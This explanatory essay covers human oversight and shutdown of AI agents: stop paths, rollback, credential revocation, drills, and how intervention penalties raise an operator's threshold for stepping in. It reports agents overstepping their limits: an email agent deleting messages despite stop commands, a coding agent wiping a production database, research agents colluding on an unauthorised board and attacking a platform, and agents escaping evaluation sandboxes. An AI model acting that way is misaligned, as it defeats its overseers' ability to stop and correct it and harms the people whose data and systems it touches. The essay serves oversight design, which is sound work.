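# Human override of supervised AI systems, and whether oversight rules delay it

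## What it means to override a supervised AI system in time

Human override is the practice of letting a person stop, correct or take over from an automated system that is going wrong. The operator is the person who supervises an AI system while it runs and may step in. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, through software tools or a machine it controls. An intervention is any act by the operator that changes what the running system does. Some organisations count interventions, ask for reasons, or treat a run that needed one as a failure. Such rules can be useful, but they also give the operator a reason to wait, which can make the intervention too late.

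Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free some space on a company server. The agent lists the folders, finds a large one that nobody has opened for months, and prepares a command to delete it. The programmer is watching the commands and vaguely remembers that the folder holds the only copy of last year's customer records. She has a few seconds to decide whether to stop the agent. If she stops it and is wrong about the folder, she loses a few minutes, but if she lets it continue and is right, the company loses its records.

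Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, faced this problem in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an autonomous agent with access to her email, to confirm before acting, but then watched it rapidly delete messages from her inbox. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it. *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes only an attempt to delete emails and adds that Yue sent repeated commands to stop. By her account, the agent had lost her instruction to seek approval during context compaction, when the software condenses a long history so that the model can keep working. Neither account suggests that Yue hesitated, but her commands had no effect.

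### Approving actions and watching them

The two basic ways to supervise an agent are to approve its actions in advance and to watch it and interrupt when necessary. Yue had asked for the first but ended up having to do the second.

When an agent needs approval, it proposes an action and waits for the user to accept it. *Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. A task with dozens of actions can produce dozens of prompts, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. In its Plan Mode, the agent asks for approval once, for the whole plan, and the user can still interrupt afterwards.

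Under monitoring, the agent acts without asking and the operator steps in when needed. People seem to move towards this approach as they gain experience. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let more actions through automatically but also interrupted more often.

Researchers often call the two arrangements human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) draw finer distinctions based on how much the person can change the result. They model the program as a machine that consults a human at certain points. In "trivial monitoring", the human can only let the program proceed or halt it, and so can prevent an answer but not change it. In an "endpoint action", the human makes one final choice, as when a driver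 picks from several routes offered by a route planner. In an "involved interaction", the human and the program pass the work back and forth with no fixed limit. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a person who can only proceed or halt is especially likely to become fatigued, or to lack the courage or perceived authority to halt. Such a person also can't make smaller corrections, so acting on a minor doubt means stopping the whole run.

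An agent that needs approval does nothing while the operator thinks, so a slow operator mostly loses time, but a monitored agent keeps acting. A rule that makes it burdensome to refuse or stop an agent will therefore tend to produce careless approvals when the agent needs approval and late stops when it is monitored.

### From a pause to a shutdown

The mildest intervention is a pause, which holds the agent where it is so the operator can look at what it is doing. A correction changes an instruction or an output and lets the work continue. An override replaces one of the system's decisions or actions with the operator's own, as when a radiologist changes a finding in a report drafted by a diagnostic program. In a takeover, the operator assumes control of the task while it continues; the usual example is a safety driver who grabs the wheel. A shutdown ends all of the system's activity, including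 any processes it has started elsewhere. If an agent has handed parts of a job to other agents working in parallel, closing its window may leave those agents running.

A stronger intervention is not always safer. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, points out that automatic shutdown is the obvious answer where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight. Someone has to stabilise it, which takes more skill and more knowledge of its current state than pressing a button.

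*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "intervention" more broadly, to include retraining a model or redesigning a system. Such changes can prevent later failures but come too late to stop one already in progress.

### Four steps, and a clock that runs through all of them

A timely correction is an intervention that takes effect before the harm it is meant to prevent. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. For questions of delay it helps to cut the sequence slightly differently, into noticing, deciding, acting and the system's response. If *T* is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, the correction is timely only when

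$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{respond}} < T$$

Delay can arise at every step, and the causes have little to do with one another.

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 shows that noticing a danger can take up nearly all the time available for an override. Chiodo and colleagues give the sequence from the official investigation. The software first registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying what it had detected. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before, roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down since 6 seconds before impact and took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, too late to make any decision.

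Sometimes *T* itself is the problem. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) relays founder Jer Crane's account that the cloud provider's system then wiped the backups too. Good Morning America's *AI agent error causes mayhem at tech company* (2026) also puts the time at about nine seconds. An attentive operator would have had to read the command, understand what it did and stop it within that time. Bainbridge had already concluded that plants that can fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build such a plant if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

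The fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019 is an example of slow deciding, though the alarm did not use AI. The alarm for the attic fire reached an employee on his third day in the job. French fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false call-outs. The employee sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not answer, when he could have rung the brigade. More than half an hour passed between the first detection and the emergency call. Chiodo and colleagues list "lacking courage" among the causes, along with poor training and an alarm message that did not give the location. Those other causes could account for much of the delay, so the case is weak evidence about courage. It does show that a procedure against false alarms added minutes to the response to a real fire.

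Yue's case involves the last two steps. She had no working way to act from her phone, and the agent continued after she sent it commands.

A rule about interventions can affect an operator's decision to step in or wait once she has noticed something. It cannot delay the alarm or slow the brakes, so only delay in deciding can be hesitation caused by the rule. Over months, a rule might also lead operators to watch less carefully, if they learn that nobody wants them to stop the system, but that would be a loss of vigilance and would need a different remedy.

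Psychologists usually separate noticing from deciding with signal detection theory. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, describes sensitivity as how different flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. Two operators with equal sensitivity can therefore stop a system at different moments because their criteria differ. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a similar effect among people who used AI advice. Designs that led with a recommendation moved users towards a lower threshold of evidence while overall accuracy stayed similar, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change.

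### Why people who only watch are late anyway

Operators can be late to override a system even when no rule discourages them. Much of the explanation goes back to Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She argued that designers regard the human as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave the human the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The human still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

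People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring for them, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

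Taking over is harder still. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator may effectively be inexperienced after months of monitoring. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must act at once has minimal information, usually when the process is already behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than normal. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than people do, the operator has no good basis for judging its decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

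She argues from earlier findings and industrial experience, and her paper reports no experiment of its own. Later work has mostly supported her argument. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch traces the paper's influence on research into automation bias and "out-of-the-loop" performance, the loss of awareness in people who no longer control the process themselves. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, also cites an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automatic control.

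Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Unlike an operator who has lost awareness, one with automation bias may have all the information in front of her and still defer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The paper also cites an audit in which Spanish police followed a risk-assessment system in 95% of cases, but this is weaker evidence of automation bias because high agreement could reflect either deference or a good tool.

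Operators can also override automation when they don't need to. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Rules that make intervening costly

An intervention penalty is a disadvantage that a rule imposes on an operator for intervening. Four kinds of rule impose such penalties, and they affect the operator in different ways.

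A rule may discourage overrides by lowering a score. A test of an agent might deduct points whenever a human helps, and a workplace might measure staff on output, which checking reduces. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that generated welfare debt notices automatically. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. Such targets could discourage overrides without mentioning them. Because this kind of penalty can be measured, an operator can decide that stopping the system is worth the lost points.

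A termination rule ends the run when a supervisor intervenes, or counts the run as a failure. Under such a rule, a brief pause may lose as much work as a full shutdown, so supervisors have less reason to choose milder interventions. The loss also grows with the work already done. Six hours into a seven-hour run, a supervisor has to decide whether a vague suspicion justifies losing six hours of work.

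A third kind of rule requires the operator to justify the intervention. The EDPS notes that operators may need to explain why they rejected an output. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written paragraph, the rule favours acceptance, especially when the operator is busy. But written reasons help engineers find faults, and Gaube and colleagues recommend recording the rationale for decisions so that others can audit them. The effect of the rule may depend largely on whether the operator has to write the reasons before or after stopping the system.

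Discipline is the harshest of the four and the hardest for an operator to quantify. According to the EDPS, operators may decline to override because they fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. In principle, operators are punished only for unneeded stops, those made when the system would have caused no harm. But they cannot tell in advance which stops will prove unneeded, so they fear punishment for all of them. The clearest case in the EDPS paper comes from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Client advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, so it is impossible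 to tell from this case how much of their passivity was due to the managers.

All four burdens fall on the operator. Engineers can also penalize the agent, which is easy to confuse with penalizing the operator because both may be called an intervention penalty. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some behaviours and not others, engineers can subtract reward each time a human steps in. This leaves the operator's reasons for stopping the system unchanged, but it trains the agent to avoid whatever tends to provoke interventions. The agent may learn to act more safely, or it may learn to act in ways that are harder for a human to see or interrupt. A penalty on the agent could therefore reduce interventions without making any operator hesitate.

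### Whether a rule moves the threshold too far

The intervention threshold is the probability of harm at which an operator decides to step in. The best threshold is above zero, since unnecessary stops waste work and sometimes create danger. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the problem is, how well the observer can detect it, and how the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome compare.

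A penalty for intervening affects only the operator's own score. Customers whose records are on a server, or a pedestrian in front of a car, gain nothing from that score. The question is therefore whether such a rule raises the threshold for intervening above the level that is best for everyone affected.

Suppose that, counting everybody's losses, the programmer should stop the agent once she thinks there is a 5% chance that the folder matters. If nervousness makes her tend to stop at 1%, a small penalty that moves her to 4% does some good. A termination rule that makes her wait until she is 40% sure does harm, even when the folder turns out not to matter. But if she already waits until 40% because she trusts the agent too much, her late stop is not evidence against the rule. Measuring the rule's effect requires knowing what she would have done without it, given the same commands on the same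 screen.

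## How stop, takeover and correction mechanisms work, and how they are tested

Once the programmer decides to stop the coding agent, whether she saves the customer records depends on the software between her button and the server. Long before the run starts, engineers determine most of the delay in the operator's action and the system's response, as well as how much work a stop destroys. An operator who expects to lose a lot of work has a reason to wait, even if no rule penalises her for stopping the system.

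### The path of a stop command

The window where an operator watches an agent is a small part of the system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, lists a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows among the system's parts. The model only produces text, including requests for actions. A separate program, the harness, connects the model to files, accounts and tools and controls which requests become actions. Telling an agent to stop therefore achieves little while its tools still work, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out.

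Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and sends payment instructions to the company's bank. It has also started a second agent to keep the suppliers' bank details up to date. Forty invoices are waiting when the clerk supervising the run notices that one supplier's account number changed yesterday, which can be a sign of fraud, and presses stop.

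The button sends a message directly to the harness, so it does not depend on the model, but it does nothing if her browser has lost its connection. If she typed "stop" into the chat instead, the harness would only add the word to the model's input, and the payments would stop only if the model complied in its next output. Summer Yue's commands to her email agent failed somewhere along this path, though it is unclear from the public accounts where.

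The harness works in rounds. In each round, it sends the model the history so far, receives a reply, carries out any action the reply requests, and adds the result to the history. The gentlest stop prevents the harness from starting another round, so the delay is the time left in the current round, which may be a fraction of a second for a lookup or several minutes for a long calculation. An engineer can also kill the harness immediately, but it may hold the only list of the actions it has started, and losing that list would leave no record of what to clean up.

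An action in progress often runs on someone else's computer. Once a bank has received a payment instruction, closing the connection does not cancel it. The harness needs a separate cancel command for each tool, and some tools offer none. A command on the company's own server can also keep running after the harness stops if it runs as an independent process.

Many systems put approved work into a queue, and a separate program with no connection to the clerk's window takes items from it one at a time. Unless the stop also freezes the queue, that program will keep sending payments the agent approved before the clerk noticed anything. A job the agent scheduled for six the next morning will also run.

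If delegated agents run in separate harnesses, each needs its own stop command. The harness that started them can pass the command on if it keeps a register of them, but not if an engineer has already killed that harness.

The agent's credentials (the keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that let it use an account) remain valid after the agent has stopped, and any other process that holds a copy can carry on in the agent's name. Revoking them may not take effect immediately, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without contacting the issuer, and will accept a revoked token until it expires. Short token lifetimes reduce this delay. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes in a post on agent identity that tightly scoped tokens, each valid for a particular receiving service, are already available. It contrasts them with ordinary API keys,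 a kind of password for programs, which are notorious for granting too much access.

Finally, engineers can block a machine's network access, which stops new requests from every process on it, including processes that nobody knew about. This does not recall anything already sent, and it does not protect local files. The coding agent can delete a folder on the server where it runs without using the network. Engineers can also cut the link between the harness and the model, which stops the model from making further decisions, but actions already in the queue will still run.

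The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, advises that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agents immediately, as quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC adds that this may take more than ending the AI process, and that controls should rapidly restrict network access and interrupt communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, which dates the advice to 20 August 2026, reports that the agency also wants organisations to run the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service separately where possible. This separation lets an engineer cut one link without taking down everything else on the machine.

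### A payment that has already gone

Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent. Gulf News gives the hypothetical example of a payment, where the business still has to find out whether the payment is pending, has been completed or can be stopped. In the clerk's case, several other things would remain if she ended only the process she could see.

| At the moment of the stop | If only the visible process ends | What would deal with it |
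|---|---|---|
| A payment that the bank has accepted | The money moves | A recall request, if the bank has not completed the payment |
| An instruction sent, with no reply yet | It may or may not go through | A search of the bank's records for the payment's reference |
| Twelve approved payments in the queue | The queue program sends them | A freeze on the queue |
| The second agent, editing supplier records | It keeps editing | A stop command of its own |
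| A valid key to the bank account | Any process with a copy can use it | Revocation, confirmed by a refused request |
| A job scheduled for the morning | It runs | Removal from the schedule |

The instruction without a reply is awkward because the bank may have paid or may never have received the message. If the clerk restarts the agent and it sends the instruction again, the bank may pay the supplier twice. Engineers can guard against this by giving each payment a unique reference, so the bank's software can reject a repeat.

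The edited records are easier to overlook. Stopping further changes does not correct the earlier ones, as Gulf News notes. If the agent replaced a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, next month's payment will go to the fraudster even if a person sends it. The clerk's screen shows no activity, so she could reasonably believe she had dealt with the problem.

A short hold on outgoing payments would help her more than a faster button. If the queue held each payment for ten minutes after approval, she would have that time to notice, decide and act. Legitimate payments would also arrive ten minutes late, but few suppliers would mind. In terms of the earlier inequality, the hold lengthens *T*, the time available before the harm, and leaves the four delays unchanged. A hold can't add time when a car has to brake for a pedestrian.

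### Immediate stops and safe states

An immediate stop ends the system's activity at whatever point it has reached. A controlled stop first brings the system to a safe state, one it can stay in for a while without causing harm. For the payment agent, this might mean having no unanswered instructions, a frozen queue and complete records. For a car, it might mean stopping at the side of the road, which takes longer than cutting the power in the middle lane but is probably safer.

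The choice turns on what happens during the extra time that a controlled stop needs. Let *p* be the probability that the system is doing harm, *h* the harm it does per second if so, and *d* the number of seconds that a controlled stop takes. Let *D* be the damage from abandoning work halfway. If the harm continues at a steady rate until the controlled stop is complete, an immediate stop does less harm on average when

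$$p \times h \times d > D$$

Suppose an agent is moving 50 customer records a second into a new database and needs 20 seconds to finish a batch. The operator suspects that the database is open to the public. If she is right and each exposed record costs the company £10, a controlled stop, which lets the batch finish, would expose another 1,000 records at a cost of £10,000. An immediate stop would leave a half-moved batch that takes £400 of staff time to sort out. The expected costs are equal if there is a 4% chance that the database is open. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the expected cost of waiting is £1,000, so she should stop the agent immediately. At 2%, it is £200, so she should let the batch finish.

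The inequality makes the controlled stop look better than it is, because it assumes that the winding-down works. The software that carries it out may be the software that has gone wrong. If the operator is worried about the model's behaviour, the model should have no part in the winding-down. A timer also helps, because the harness or the network gateway then ends everything if the system has not reached a safe state within 20 seconds.

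An operator can often stop parts of a software agent immediately and leave the rest for later, which a car doesn't allow. The clerk could immediately block the agent's access to the bank, because payments are hard to reverse, but leave the harness running so that its list of actions isn't lost. She could then deal with the queue and the records at a normal pace. I suspect this would be best for a lot of office work, since an agent that can't reach anything outside is close to harmless and an engineer can still inspect it.

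In their joint guidance, the five countries ask vendors for agents that "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios", as quoted in Autokaam's *Five Eyes spook shops warn agentic AI too wonky*. Stopping works where waiting is harmless, as it usually is with an invoice, but not for an aircraft in flight. It also depends on the agent registering uncertainty when it should, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on.

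### Correcting an agent without shutting it down

The smallest correction is to block one action. The clerk rejects the suspicious payment and lets the other 39 go ahead. The block has to sit outside the model, in the harness or in a gateway that all requests pass through. The NCSC suggests proxies of this kind, which can hold any communication outside agreed boundaries until a person approves it. Blocking one action does not change the agent's goal, so the agent may try to reach it another way. If it still has an unpaid invoice on its list, it might split the payment in two or use a different account. The clerk would do better to block all payments to that supplier.

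She can also edit the agent's state, meaning its instructions, its history and any notes it has saved. Here she would delete the new account number and add a warning. But the number may exist in several places, such as a summary of the history, the second agent's instructions and the supplier database. Corrections can also disappear later. The NCSC warns that an agent may lose important constraints when software compresses its history, and that organisations may need to repeat critical instructions. An operator should therefore check after a long run that her correction is still there.

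Rolling back means returning to an earlier saved state. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of the comments that organisations sent to NIST, reports that monitoring with rollback is among the most repeated requests. Rollback can be simple inside a single database, where engineers group related changes into a transaction that takes effect either completely or not at all. Restoring a whole database from a copy made at ten o'clock is cruder, because it also discards every genuine order that customers have placed since then.

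Rollback fails when it restores only part of what changed. If an engineer restores the agent's history to 10:00 but the bank paid a supplier at 10:05, the agent will see the invoice as unpaid and pay it again. If she restores the company's records but not the agent's history, the agent will treat some invoices as paid that the records list as unpaid. She has to restore both to the same moment and then reconcile them with the bank's records, which she cannot roll back. For a payment or an email, the only remedy is a further action, such as a refund or an apology. The saved copies also have to be stored where the agent cannot access them, unlike the backups that PocketOS lost.

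In a takeover, the clerk pays the remaining suppliers herself. She needs her own access to the bank and a list of what the agent has finished and what is pending. The list should preferably come from the bank and the gateway, since the agent's own summary may contain the error that made her step in. The agent must no longer have access, or she and the agent may both pay the same invoice. A good handover list can help her catch up on the invoices faster, but it would help someone taking over a vehicle at speed much less.

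### Conditions for starting again

A restart can repeat the harm if the cause is still there. Gulf News recommends that staff first check unfinished transactions, correct the records and find out whether any scheduled work is still active. For more serious failures, the most detailed advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices published on 16 October 2026 by the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.) The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

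The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says that before agents restart, staff should confirm that the monitors, logging, lists of permitted network connections, shutdown mechanisms and other layers of containment all work. They should also have preserved the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires. This is another reason not to shut everything down at once, since some evidence may exist only in a running machine's memory. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should start or resume training runs, evaluations and deployments only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk.

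Requiring the leadership's approval to resume makes sense after an agent has broken out of its test environment. If a company required it after every pause, an operator who wanted ten seconds to read a command would need an executive's permission to continue, and she would soon learn not to pause. The agencies note that whether some practices apply may depend on how severe the incident is. A sensible reading would let the operator lift a brief pause herself and require the leadership's approval only when an agent has exceeded its limits.

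### What to arrange before anything goes wrong

An agent with less access is easier to stop. The NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, an enclosure that controls which local and network resources they can reach, with network access off by default where possible. Turner describes four levels of network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access to no external access, where the agent uses a model on local hardware. With unrestricted access, staff trying to stop an agent may not even be able to list the places where its work might continue. The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation.

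Revoking an agent's access also depends on whether the access belongs to the agent alone. If the payment agent uses the clerk's own login, cutting it off locks her out just when she needs to recall a payment, and the bank's records cannot show which of them did what. NIST's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten tenets that address this problem. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and a record it cannot alter should show what it did.

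Traceability would let the clerk's stop command reach the second agent, and temporary access would limit the damage if it didn't. But NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so for now these are design goals rather than features companies can buy.

Someone also needs the authority to use the controls. In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The August advice recommends making named individuals or groups responsible for an agent's activity. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise, and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective.

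NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios, and infrastructure to enforce it automatically. According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies should cover failed controls, monitors that have gone down or been tampered with, and unintended activity by the agent. Under such a policy, an operator whose monitor goes down has grounds to stop the run even if the agent has shown no sign of misbehaviour.

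In that document, the agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. They count an agent's actions as instructed even if an attacker hid the instructions in a file. A fraudulent invoice with hidden text might therefore make the payment agent send money to a thief without causing a control incident under this definition. The distinction is useful to investigators, who want to know whether the agent or an attacker was the source of the actions. A company would be making a mistake if it copied the distinction into its rule for pressing stop, because the clerk should act the same way in both cases and has no time to tell them apart.

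OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts deals with hesitation more directly. Gulf News reports that the company says staff should pause the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If responders are still unsure by then, the activity should be paused. The rule still allows up to half an hour of further activity, which would have been far too long to prevent the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

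### Running a shutdown drill

A company that says it can stop its agents should be able to demonstrate it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has issued an executive order asking experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work. Homeland Security News Wire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells agents to stand down, then checks that they can no longer access systems and have stopped acting. Under this proposal, agents would have no access to systems until they passed the drill.

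For the payment company, a useful drill would begin with a copy of the whole system connected to a simulated bank. Staff would start the usual number of agents and wait until there is work at every stage: an unanswered instruction, items in the queue, a delegated agent partway through a task, a scheduled job and a valid key. A drill with idle agents would show very little because they are easy to stop.

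Agents that work together should be tested together, because separate tests can miss what they do as a group. Homeland Security News Wire reports that in the July 2026 tests at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the numbers do not apply to office systems. But the tests show that a list of the agents meant to be connected may leave out others that are also in contact.

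The operator then gives the ordinary stop command, and staff wait a few minutes to see what keeps running. They should revoke the credentials only after this wait, and cut the network after another. If they took all three steps at once and all activity stopped, they would not know which step had worked, and might keep relying on a stop command that does nothing. In a real emergency, they would take all three steps together.

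Someone other than the operator should check the result, using evidence that the agents could not have written, because their own report that they have stopped is weak evidence. The simulated bank's ledger will show whether any payments arrived after the command. The gateway's log will show attempted connections, and the NCSC recommends making such logs immutable where possible. The checker can try the old key and see whether the bank refuses it. She can also plant decoys, known as canaries, in places that no agent should reach, which the US agencies suggest as a way to detect agents outside their bounds. She has to wait until after six the next morning to find out whether the scheduled job still runs.

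NIST, NSA and CISA recommend testing control measures with both people and AI systems playing the attacker before anyone relies on them. They say AI systems should play the attacker only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

A single "shutdown time" hides too much. The organisation should report at least these intervals, all measured from the operator's command:

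- the time until the last new action by any agent;
- the time until the last effect outside the system, such as a payment reaching the bank;
- the time until every service refuses the old credentials;
- the time until an independent checker confirms a safe state.

A test report should also give the delay between the first sign of trouble and the operator's command, though only unannounced drills can measure it. An operator who expects a drill will press the button promptly, so her result is useful evidence about the software but almost no evidence of whether she would hesitate during ordinary work.

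The organisation should publish the slowest stop time and the number of failures, because averages are misleading here. If 19 stops take two seconds each and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is about 32 seconds, which is far from any of the actual times. The organisation should also not read too much into a clean record. If a stop works in all of 20 independent drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 drills without a failure, and below 0.1% about 3,000. The Technology Policy Institute's summary mentions a submission from Princeton which argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. No company will demonstrate that reliability with an annual exercise, so engineers would have to automate most of the drills.

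Real incidents sometimes provide response times too. On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity evaluation. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, and it reports that it contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovery. That figure is useful, but it excludes the time the agents were active before discovery, and people outside the institute were exposed during that time too.

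### How the design determines what a stop costs

The most obvious drawback of stopping a system is lost work, and how much is lost depends on how often the system saves its progress. A stop loses the whole run so far if the system never saves, but at most ten minutes of work, and five on average, if it saves every ten minutes.

Saving takes time too, so there is a best interval. Suppose that each save takes *c* seconds, that stops occur once every *M* seconds on average, and that the system saves every *s* seconds. The share of time lost is roughly

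$$\frac{c}{s} + \frac{s}{2M}$$

where the first term is the time spent saving and the second is the work lost in stops. It is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2cM}$. With saves of 30 seconds and one stop every five hours, the best interval is about 17 minutes, and the total loss is just under 6% of running time. An organisation that wants its operators to stop more readily should save more often than this, since the formula counts only time and gives no weight to what operators do when a stop looks expensive.

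The other main drawback is a wider outage when systems share a key or a switch. If the payment agent uses the same key as the payroll software, revoking the key also stops salary payments. If ten agents run behind one gateway with a single switch, operators who doubt one agent must halt all ten. Separate identities and network links avoid this, but they cost money to set up and maintain. The joint guidance from the five countries, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, accepts that sort of expense and advises organisations to plan for "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

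These consequences of stopping a system make it harder to tell whether a rule caused a late stop. An operator whose only control takes down the company's whole payment system will hesitate even under very lenient rules. If her company also disciplines people for unneeded stops, her delay could come from either source, and ending the discipline might change very little until engineers give her a control that stops less of the system. A rule can also discourage stops that would otherwise do no harm. Engineers may build a pause that loses no work, but a termination rule that counts every pause as a failed run will still give operators a reason to avoid using it.

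## When an operator should intervene, and what a penalty changes

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's shared files, and its operator begins to suspect that it is deleting documents people still need. If the agent empties the recycle bin, staff will spend 100 hours reconstructing what they lost. If the operator stops it first, they will spend 2 hours sorting out a half-finished job. She has to decide how strong her suspicion must be before she stops the agent.

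Let *c* be the cost of stopping, *H* the harm that stopping prevents, and *p* the probability that the harm will happen if she does nothing. Stopping costs *c* whether or not she is right, while letting the agent continue costs *pH* on average. Stopping is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{c}{H}$$

With *c* = 2 and *H* = 100, the best threshold is 2%. If she always stops the agent at exactly that point, 49 of every 50 stops will be unneeded. A manager who looked only at her unneeded stops might think she stops the agent too readily, although she is doing what the company should want.

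### The operator's own threshold

The operator doesn't bear all of these costs herself. Let α be her share of the cost of stopping, β her share of the harm, and *k* a personal penalty she pays for stopping. The shares cover anything she cares about, including her reputation and her conscience. She will stop the agent when the harm she expects to bear, *pβH*, exceeds *αc* + *k*, so her threshold is

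$$p > \frac{\alpha c + k}{\beta H}$$

If she would do a tenth of the extra work in either case, then α = β = 0.1. Stopping would add 0.2 hours to her work and the harm would add 10, so her threshold is 2%, the same as the company's. The equal shares cancel out, so even an operator with a small stake can have the right threshold.

Now suppose the company makes her write a report after every stop, which takes half an hour. With *k* = 0.5, her threshold rises to 0.7/10, or 7%. At a 5% chance of harm she lets the agent continue, which costs the company 5 hours on average when a stop would have cost 2. (The half hour is a cost to the company too, but counting it raises the best threshold only to 2.5%.)

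The higher threshold turns into a delay if her suspicion grows gradually. If *p* starts at 0.5% and doubles every minute, it reaches 2% after 2 minutes and 7% after 3.8, so the report delays her by 1.8 minutes. This changes the outcome only if the agent empties the bin between those two times. Before minute 2 she would have been late anyway, and after 3.8 she is still in time. In general, the delay is

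$$\text{doubling time} \times \log_2\frac{\text{threshold with the penalty}}{\text{threshold without it}}$$

If the probability doubled every second, the same report would delay her by less than 2 seconds, and if it doubled every day, by nearly 2 days. If new evidence raised the probability straight from 1% to 90%, the report would cause no delay. Penalties should therefore matter most where trouble builds up slowly and ambiguously.

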